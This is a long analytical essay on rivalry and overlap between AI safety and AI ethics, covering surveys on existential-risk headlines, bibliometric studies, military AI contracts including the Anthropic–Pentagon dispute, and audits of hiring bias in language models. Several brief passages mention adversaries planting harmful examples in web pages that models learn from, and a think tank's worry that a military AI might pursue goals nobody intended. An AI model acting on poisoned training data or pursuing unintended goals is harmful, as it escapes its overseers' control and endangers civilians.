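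Häggström thinks that Grunewald's results point "quite clearly" to a substantial gain for AI ethics in 2023, but he also warns that other causes could explain it. The obvious one is ChatGPT, which had just made AI a subject of everyday conversation and would have raised interest in all of AI's dangers even without the letters. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so a change of mood in the spring might not have affected their decisions by December. Grunewald's evidence makes a collapse in support for AI ethics very unlikely, but AI ethics might have grown faster without the letters.

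### What frightening headlines do to readers

An experiment can separate the effect of alarm from the effect of ChatGPT, because the researcher chooses which participants think about catastrophe. Friedrich tried this with students in *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals* (2023), a four-week project for a course on AI governance. Some students answered questions about AI safety before questions about AI bias, and others did the reverse. He asked how significant each problem was, and whether they supported policy and research funding to deal with it.

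Students who had started with safety were no less concerned about bias on any of the three measures and were somewhat more supportive of policy against it. In *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*, a summary of the project, Friedrich reports that concern about safety and concern about bias tended to go together (correlation 0.28).

He calls the survey tiny, and it had only 82 respondents, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. Only the policy result was significant among six comparisons (three measures in each direction). Even if question order had no effect, six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

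Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a much larger test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

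Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The headlines about catastrophe did alarm people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction claim predicts that they would also lower people's ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses:

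| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
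| Their impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they were testing many hypotheses. Only one result in the table, a rise in concern, has a p value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment comes very close and is the study's best evidence for distraction. But Hoes and Gilardi didn't find it again in their third experiment, which had more participants. The p value from that experiment implies that a fall of more than about a fifth of a point is unlikely. The earlier result was probably a fluke or an exaggeration of a much smaller effect.

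In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This suggests that fear of catastrophe had not made the public forget the present harms that concern AI ethics activists, at least in 2024.

But the participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so we can't tell from the experiments what years of alarming coverage would do. More importantly, participants didn't have to choose between risks and could rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that people can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but they didn't study editors, officials or donors, who have to divide limited pages, time and money among risks.

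### What governments made room for

By late 2023, heads of government were discussing existential risk. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics who wanted to push the subject aside, mentions discussions in the White House and 10 Downing Street, and a speech in the European Parliament. That November, Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that they weren't playing down bias, misinformation or job losses, which they thought existing national and international bodies could handle better.

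The summit's two-day programme had limited time, and present harms got the smaller part of it. But Britain would probably not have held the summit at all without the alarm about catastrophe. AI ethics therefore got one more roundtable than it would have had with no summit, but two or three fewer than it would have had at a summit on AI's harms in general.

President Biden issued an executive order on AI two days before the summit began. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities, and Buolamwini welcomed how comprehensive it was. An executive order has no fixed length, so addressing catastrophic risks didn't require leaving out present harms. In Europe, concern about catastrophe may even have helped to address present harms. Friedrich points out that members of the European Parliament wrote their own version of the pause letter, although they doubted its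 claims about existential risk. He thinks this possibly sped up the EU's AI Act, which treats hiring software as high-risk.

Not all British politicians shared the summit's priorities. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from immediate issues, though it didn't rule catastrophe out. But the near-term security risks it listed were cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, so a government could follow its advice and still do nothing about biased hiring or data labellers' pay.

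In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, a central subject of AI ethics.

Fear of extinction was probably not the cause. The government dropped the word "safety" at the same time, and fraud and child abuse are present harms. Security seems to have displaced bias, and work on catastrophe survived partly because much of it is also work on security. A critic could reply that the government had founded the institute out of concern about the most advanced models, so bias was bound to be the easiest thing to cut. That seems right. A new institute's founding purpose can determine what it gives up later, even after the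 original alarm has faded, and this is a better argument that concern about catastrophe crowds out present harms than any of the survey results.

### Money and careers

Nobody appears to have measured how funding for both fields has changed over time, and the available figures are hard to compare. The ten foundations promised $200 million for AI ethics without setting a date, while Coefficient Giving had already committed $205 million to AI by late 2025. Neither figure includes spending by companies and governments.

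Funding totals wouldn't show whether AI safety crowds out work on present harms, because that depends on what donors would have done otherwise. The Ford and MacArthur foundations pay for much of the independent work on present harms, and nothing in their 2023 grants indicates that they were moving from that work to AI safety. Without AI safety, Coefficient's donor might have funded causes other than AI ethics, so most private money for the two fields may come from separate pools. People still have to choose within a single budget. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts this, but argues that measures against one kind of AI risk mostly help with the others or do no harm.

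Interviews that Bo and colleagues held with 17 researchers from both fields provide some evidence about careers. One doctoral student said that their adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the social questions they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another researcher had fully planned a study of how people interact with AI, but it would have cost about $300,000 and a major grant fell through. A third estimated that a paper based on computation costs less than $1,000.

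These pressures discourage young researchers from studying the people AI affects. But they come from the cost and low prestige of such research, and would exist even if nobody worried about extinction. A researcher testing whether chatbots manipulate people would face them, while one measuring bias with an automated benchmark would avoid most of them. The interviewees had volunteered and many already did research with people, so they may have felt these pressures more than most researchers do.

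### Two literatures that seldom meet

If the two fields were fighting over every grant and headline, their papers might be expected to argue with each other. Most of them don't mention each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh arrived at their figure of 95.4% for disengagement by scoring papers, from a collection of 3,555, on two scales from 1 to 4. One measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions. The other measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Treating scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four possibilities:

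| Type of paper | Deals with the other field's positions | Combines the two fields' concerns | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | A lot | Little | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Little | A lot | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | A lot | A lot | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. An ethics paper is more than four times as likely as a safety paper to confront the other field, for instance by arguing that a focus on future threats hides harms that have already happened. But only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers did this in more than seven years, and researchers who dislike the other field mostly say so outside their papers.

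GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, assigned the scores. The two researchers checked 272 papers, including every paper the model had initially placed in one of the three rare groups. At first they agreed with the model only moderately, scoring 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons persuaded them, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. A person who hadn't seen those reasons would probably agree with the model less often. This hardly threatens the finding that most papers ignore the other field, but the rare groups contain so few papers that a few changed scores would matter.

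Kasirzadeh's employer, Google DeepMind, might well prefer friendlier critics, but the researchers have published their data and code, so anyone who suspects bias can repeat the count. A more important limit is that they studied what papers contain but not who paid for them, although they say that funding and lobbying may be the main causes of confrontation.

Roytburg and Miller found a similar gap between the two groups in their network of co-authors, but their comparison with chance makes it look smaller than the headline figures do. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author through a chain of up to five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random.

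They also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes from one field to the other. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence seems to come from the way scientists work together, since a few prolific people connect everyone else in almost any field. Losing those people would hurt contact within safety and within ethics as well as between them.

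AI safety and AI ethics researchers may disagree less than their separate literatures suggest. Bo and her colleagues asked 93 of them to rate four risks by likelihood and severity. They rated both biased decisions and human extinction as higher risks, and ratings were similar among technical, social and governance researchers. Most of the sample had attended a conference on making AI both safe and ethical, so it probably included few people who despise the other field.

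### Proposals for joint work

Researchers were trying to bring the two fields together well before the letters of 2023. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the split between the fields was a mistake and that their connections deserved more attention. For example, if nobody can explain why a hiring program rejected someone, it will be even harder to explain what a far more capable system is planning.

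In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that ethics and safety researchers cooperate politically through an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for people supporting the same rule for different reasons. An ethics researcher might want outside audits to catch discrimination, and a safety researcher might want them to catch dangerous capabilities. They could ask a legislature together to require audits without settling which danger is greater.

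Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose "critical bridging", in which AI safety and AI ethics researchers first state where they disagree and then work on problems that need both fields. One such problem is a safeguard that reduces one harm but worsens another. For example, earlier research found that methods for reducing toxic language in chatbots could bias the models against marginalised groups. An engineer who measured only toxicity would record an improvement and miss the bias, which an ethics researcher would notice by asking which users were now worse off. Researchers need both measurements to judge the safeguard properly.

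Roytburg and Miller similarly suggest benchmarks that require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly, which would force researchers to deal openly with any conflict between the two goals. They also want conferences to create joint tracks in which technical and social scientists must write papers together, and reviewers from both backgrounds judge them.

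Better benchmarks won't resolve some conflicts between the two fields. A reader of Friedrich's summary objected that safety policy analysts have often wanted only a few companies to build advanced AI, because fewer rivals means less of a race. That would concentrate power in companies that ethics researchers already consider too powerful. Alexander's reluctant idea of letting only three big companies research AGI is one such policy. The reader added that a government that truly feared extinction would sacrifice civil liberties to prevent it. Friedrich answered that the fields disagree about facts, not moral principles, and that competition law and taxes could limit the companies' power. This might work if the competition law took effect along with the restrictions, but if it came later, the three companies would already have a legal monopoly and would lobby against it.

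Cooperation between the fields can also be superficial. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may invoke the other field's concerns as "rhetorical cover" while keeping their own methods and priorities. They associate this danger with compartmentalized coexistence, which is about twice as common in safety papers as in ethics papers. In their data, papers in the three rare groups mention discrimination and similar harms as a risk more often than disengaged papers do (42–50% against 35%), but work on techniques for fairness less often (18–25% against 30%). This is roughly the pattern we would expect if researchers were adding a paragraph about bias to look responsible. However, the differences are too small to be reliable with so few papers, and a paper can help to reduce discrimination without inventing a new technique.

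Some people who have tried joint work are disappointed with it. Bo recruited most of her interviewees at one conference, where, one interviewee said, "the safety groups have money and presence". Another called the conference's attempts at bridging superficial. Bo and her co-authors also worry about "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human participants to a technical study to make it look more valid.

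An ethics researcher who joins a safety project could easily end up in the same position, named on the paper but with no say in what it recommends. Before she accepts, she could ask whether she could publish a finding that the hiring program still marks women down, and whether anyone would have to delay the release because of it.

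## Military use: what each side did

Military contracts are a good test of the charge that good relations with AI companies keep safety researchers quiet. The harm can be immediate, the people at risk have no say, and anyone who objects is criticising a particular customer. If the charge is right, we would expect safety researchers to object to this work less than ethics researchers do, especially when it is done by the company they have the closest ties to.

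Nobody appears to have counted which safety and ethics groups spoke up about military contracts and policy changes. A fair count would require searching the websites, forums and social media of a fixed list of groups for the same number of weeks after each contract or policy change. The objections described here come from news reports and the objectors' own pages. These sources can show that a group objected, but a group's absence from them is weak evidence that it stayed silent, because reporters tend to call the critics they already know.

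### From Project Maven to Palantir

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to find vehicles and other objects in drone footage. After Google's part in it became public in March 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to their chief executive that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, helped organise the protest. Hundreds of academics supported it, fearing that Maven was a step towards machines that kill without a human decision. In June, Google said it would let the contract lapse. It also published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

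Safety researchers were campaigning about weapons too. In 2015 FLI, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, published a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of AI researchers signed it, including Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis. In July 2018, Hassabis and Shane Legg also signed an FLI pledge not to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind's founders had reportedly made Google promise, when it bought their company, to keep their technology out of military work. But the letter and the pledge were about weapons that choose their own targets, whereas Maven helped people analyse video, so they don't show what safety researchers thought of Maven.

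After Google withdrew from Maven, other companies continued the project, including Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. Maven came to help choose targets, and an American official called it "exceptionally critical to our function", according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A top official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, reports that the military now says it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes.

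Meanwhile, three developers relaxed their rules:

| When | Company | Earlier rule | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | No weapons development and no "military and warfare" | No use to harm people or to "develop or use weapons", but other military work allowed |
| June and November 2024 | Anthropic | The general usage policy, with its limits on surveillance and weapons | Exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies, then a partnership with Palantir to supply defence and intelligence agencies |
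| February 2025 | Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Both promises removed, with a commitment to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

OpenAI said some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it was building with a Pentagon research agency, fitted its mission. Two critics responded in The Intercept. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had worked at OpenAI, warned that inaccurate and biased models would probably lead to more civilian deaths. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, pointed out that OpenAI had changed its policy while Israel was using AI to choose targets in Gaza. When Anthropic announced its Palantir deal that November, Timnit Gebru remarked sarcastically on how much the company cared about existential risk.

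In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, which they said went against its principles. Nine months later, Google removed the promises they had relied on. Hassabis, who had signed the FLI letter and the pledge, co-wrote the announcement, which said democracies should lead in AI development. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International objected. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Goes to War*.

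### The AI Now Institute's case

Khlaaf later became AI Now's chief AI scientist, and she and her colleagues have made the fullest case against such deals. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that policymakers had fixated on the hypothetical danger of a model helping someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Armies were already using AI for surveillance and for finding targets, where mistakes kill civilians. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, made developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Almost no existing model had used that many, so the reporting rules didn't cover the models armies were using.

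This is a specific version of the complaint about who sets the agenda, because biological weapons are among the dangers safety researchers test for most.

The paper also makes two security arguments. Commercial models learn from personal data that companies collect from the web or buy from brokers, and such data can help to target people as well as advertisements. Enemies could also extract this data from a trained model, or plant harmful examples in web pages that a model will learn from. Khlaaf and her co-authors therefore suggest keeping military systems separate from commercial models and personal data. They admit that models built only for the military would still make mistakes and could still leak data.

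A second paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), is about the methods of AI safety. It begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the mathematical analysis of risk. Starr thought that engineers should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Safety engineers turn decisions like this into limits on how often a safety mechanism may fail. The lowest of four standard levels allows at most one failure in every ten times the mechanism is needed, and the highest allows at most one in 10,000.

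A traditional safety case must show that a system meets such a threshold in a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of keeping the term but dropping the threshold, which they call "safety revisionism". A developer may claim that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what counts as one or how small the chance must be. An officer who sees the words "safety case" could then assume that the model meets a military standard it hasn't been tested against. The safety cases that OpenAI began to require in 2026 raise the same problem if the company sets the threshold itself.

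Khlaaf and Myers West think the supposed race with China makes people accept this. Their examples of such reasoning include an article by Dario Amodei and a former White House official, and another by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that the United States set strict limits for nuclear systems during the Cold War, and that unreliable software weakens an army. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, notes that Hendrycks and Schmidt also wrote a strategy paper with the head of Scale AI, which had recently won a major defence contract.

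They worry most when several AI systems feed into one another along the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. In a hypothetical chain of four systems that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, all four would be right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf describes an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli army's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. A model confused a payment with a "payload", and people were wrongly put on a target list. Somebody caught the error, but she doubts that operators under time pressure always will.

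The argument has weak points. Khlaaf puts the accuracy and reliability of these systems at 30% to 60%, but she also argues that general scores can't show how well a system does a specific job. Outsiders don't know how often Claude's recommendations to the military are wrong. She can fairly reply that the people who deploy a system have to prove it works. She and Myers West also refuse to judge AI against human performance, because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. But a commander has to choose between AI and humans, and should want to know which kills fewer civilians.

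Most of the documents the critics discuss come from companies and governments, so their case against independent safety researchers is weaker. Alignment research may help with the problem they describe. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that a military system might pursue goals nobody intended, a risk separate from unreliability that may grow as systems become more capable.

### Anthropic's two limits

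According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the American military was using Claude widely by early 2026, reportedly including in the January operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two of them: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

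The Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree. Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened both to label the company a "supply chain risk", a term for suppliers that endanger national security, and to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act. Birchtree's *Anthropic does the bare minimum, but these days that's impressive* (2026) quotes him calling the two threats contradictory. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic says it won't give US military unconditional AI use* (2026) reports his answer: "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

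Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. According to The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* (2026), he said that mass surveillance posed "serious, novel risks to our fundamental liberties", but that fully autonomous weapons might one day be useful and only lacked the necessary guardrails for now. His second objection could therefore disappear as the technology improves.

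He also emphasized how much the company had agreed to. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and said Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In an interview, he said the company accepted about 98% to 99% of the uses the Pentagon wanted, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*.

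The Pentagon rejected the limits on 27 February, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The United States attacked Iran the next day. The military allegedly used Claude in the strikes, hours after Trump's order, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Anthropic AI reportedly used in US Israel strikes on Iran*.

OpenAI then agreed to supply its models for classified work. It said the agreement prohibited using them for domestic surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. The Verge's *AI vs. the Pentagon* had reported that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms but was trying to get the same limits as Anthropic. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) said the agreement still seemed to let the government analyse bulk data on Americans, such as search histories and location records, without a warrant.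 OpenAI's and Vox's accounts could both be true if the agreement doesn't count analysing lawfully obtained data as surveillance.

### Objections from both directions

Human Rights Watch (2026), in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, saw the rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards on weapons. An Amazon Web Services employee told The Verge that the industry now seemed to be about making it "easier to surveil and deport and kill people". On 6 March, protesters against OpenAI's agreement put up robot-dog signs on the National Mall in Washington. Jacobine (2026) reposted Amodei's statement on the Effective Altruism Forum the day it appeared, which shows that people in the movement noticed the dispute but not what they thought of it.

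Other critics thought Anthropic's limits were too weak. Khlaaf called them "safety theater". A decision-support system recommends a target and a person approves it, while an autonomous weapon needs no approval. She considers this difference superficial in practice, because people tend to accept a computer's recommendations, especially under pressure. She argues that if Anthropic admits Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, Claude isn't reliable enough to recommend targets either.

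Her argument depends on how carefully people check the recommendations. If a system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, officers who catch 90% of the errors would let 10 through, while those who catch 20% would let 80 through. According to Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains*, Claude, used inside Maven, helped identify more than 1,000 targets in Iran in about 24 hours. A single team checking them one by one in that time would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Several teams would have had longer, but nobody has published how the checking was done.

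On the first day of the war, American forces struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 175 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve, according to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*. Khlaaf says it remains unclear whether AI played any part in choosing the school.

Two weeks later, four human rights and legal groups filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. They argued that Anthropic's case overlooked the harm from semi-autonomous targeting, and they accused the Pentagon of using Claude to commit war crimes, according to Abolitionist Law Center's *Investigating Domestic Conduct Fueling War Crimes Abroad*. Michael De Dora of Access Now, one of the four groups, said in Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026) that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon "gets to define for themselves the safe or lawful use" of AI in targeting.

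A former OpenAI team lead joined this criticism as a co-author of *Testing the Limits* (Dorsey, 2026), which says that the companies' limits "set a remarkably low bar" because they draw attention to extreme cases and away from the targeting tools the companies are helping to build now. More than 200 groups, led by Access Now and Amnesty International, have since demanded an immediate end to the use of AI in kill chains.

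### Two courts and two laws

On 3 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The company received the letter the next day. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic would go to court and that the ban covered only the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She ruled that it violated the First Amendment and that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

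On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether the Pentagon's decision was reasonable. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. The majority didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that this law, unlike the other, didn't require a bad motive.

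On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the company. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* says they complained that the Pentagon had announced its decision four days before making the formal determination and supplied its reasons afterwards.

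On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by 4 December, so the second designation still applied.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities". He also described broader restrictions than Amodei had, saying that Anthropic ruled out weapons development and battlefield management software. If he is right, the company refused more than two uses, but outsiders would need the full contract to check.

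### Whether a developer can set limits

Defenders of close ties argue that a developer can set limits on military use only if it takes part. Anthropic set two limits and kept to them, at a cost it puts at billions of dollars in lost business. If its example helped OpenAI get similar terms, that would be some evidence for Amodei's "race to the top".

But Anthropic lost its place by insisting on its limits, and the appeals court accepted that its attempt to apply them was evidence that the company was a risk. The former officials warned that this could discourage other developers from setting safeguards. Limits are also hard to enforce. If the military can't tell whether it used AI in a particular strike, the developer is unlikely to know either. Vox concludes that one company's restraint may matter little when another will supply the same service, and that only the government can reliably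 stop itself from automating its bombing decisions.

Amodei's other defence is that democracies need capable AI to protect themselves from autocracies. Khlaaf and Myers West deny that untested models provide effective weapons, though they don't deny that democracies need such weapons. Testing could settle much of this disagreement, at least for a particular task. A model might be reliable enough to find flaws in software but not to identify a person from an intercepted phone call, and needing it for the first task wouldn't justify using it for the second.

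### What the dispute says about silence

The dispute is good evidence against the claim that good relations produce total silence. A company full of safety researchers openly defied a powerful customer, partly over civil liberties, which ethics researchers also care about. But the company had already accepted defence work, and its two limits did nothing to protect civilians in Iran from strikes that a person approved. The limits also match dangers Amodei already feared. According to Vox, he worries that autocrats could use AI to watch everyone and to replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on their own people.

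A company's refusal is also different from a researcher's criticism of her own company. In February 2026 a safety researcher could condemn the Pentagon and please Anthropic at the same time. The 2024 Palantir deal is a better test of whether safety researchers would criticise Anthropic, because objecting to the deal meant criticising the company. The best-known objection came from Gebru, an ethics researcher. Safety researchers who said nothing may have wanted to keep their access to Claude, but they may also have approved of the deal or paid it little attention.

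FLI's record suggests that access to AI companies doesn't fully explain why many safety researchers neglected targeting software. FLI has campaigned against the frontier developers' plans and has little reason to protect them, yet its best-known campaigns on military AI were also about weapons that choose their own targets. Many researchers may have neglected targeting software because they were more worried about other dangers.

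## Bias and labour harms: what each side did

Bias and data labelling are harder for safety researchers to set aside than targeting software, which they can plausibly say isn't their subject. Developers use the same training to discourage prejudiced answers and to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and that training depends partly on people who read and rate text for low pay.

### Race and gender in hiring tests

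Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of applications that differ only in the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave a similar test to 14 language models. Each time, they gave the model a real American job posting and one invented candidate, and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. For each model, they compared 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.

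The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 2023, usually treated both candidates alike. But in 953 pairs it accepted only the White candidate, and in 443 only the Black one, which gives a gap of:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

A Black applicant to 100 jobs would therefore get about two fewer interviews than an otherwise identical White applicant. An earlier experiment with large American employers found a gap of 1.6 percentage points among human recruiters.

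None of the 13 later models clearly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and the other six showed a weak gap in the same direction or none. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-3.5 therefore fits the description of a hiring program that marks women down, but most of the newer models discriminate against men instead.

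Gao and his colleagues think developers' later training probably caused the reversal, but they had only one model from 2023 and didn't test the training itself. They also tested general-purpose models, not the products that employers buy, so their audit can't be used to judge the discrimination claims against Workday, which sells screening software to many large employers. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face a class action by people who say it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

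*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some freely downloadable models favoured non-White candidates when a job advertisement used inclusive language, and penalised them when it mentioned "cultural fit". An employer could therefore pass an audit using one advertisement and still discriminate when using another with different wording.

### What the system cards report

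When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes how it tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which came out on 30 June, divides its pages like this:

| Subject | Pages | Number of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (weapons, automated AI research, alignment risk) | 10–27 | 18 |
| Hacking ability | 28–34 | 7 |
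| Bias and integrity | 47–52 | 6 |
| Alignment | 66–96 | 31 |
| Welfare of the model itself | 97–113 | 17 |

The six pages on bias and integrity also cover political bias and elections, and only about two deal with the kind of bias AI ethics researchers mostly study. Those two report results on a benchmark called BBQ. One example question is whether an old man or a young one had trouble with a phone app. If the text doesn't include the answer, a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. Anthropic gave almost three times as many pages to whether Claude might be suffering as to the whole section on bias.

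Page counts are a crude measure, because the results of a large bias test can fit in one table while a new kind of alignment test may need a long explanation. But a test like BBQ isn't a hiring audit. An employer reading the card would learn more about whether Claude could help build a biological weapon than about how it ranks job applicants.

OpenAI's priorities look similar. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven "most important things to know" about the safety of the launch. They include hacking, attempts to bypass the safeguards, alignment, and how well people can monitor the model, but not discrimination. The list shows what OpenAI wanted readers to notice, not everything it tested.

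Companies expand their work on bias when a powerful customer asks for it. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic said it trains and tests Claude for bias in terms of "political even-handedness". Anthropic scored its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Meta's Llama 4, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also reported that the Trump administration's new procurement rules were forcing AI companies to respond to complaints about political bias. Job applicants don't have the government's buying power. If commercial pressure determines which bias a company measures, the safety staff's indifference can't fully explain the thin reporting on race and gender.

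*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) advises against setting fairness targets for a general-purpose model. In hiring, such a target might require the selection rate for women to be at least 80% of the rate for men, so that an employer who picks half the men picks at least 40% of the women. A developer can't know every use of a general-purpose model in advance, which is a fair reason not to promise a particular result. The paper recommends that developers test their models under different designs and inputs, and publish enough for others to judge fairness in a particular use. A system card would be an obvious place to publish this.

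### Whether safety training removes bias or hides it

A model can do well on a bias test because it treats people equally, or because developers have trained it to avoid answers that look prejudiced. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3, one with alignment training and one without. They asked the model directly whether it agreed that, for example, "black" goes with "revolver", and tested it indirectly by having it match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

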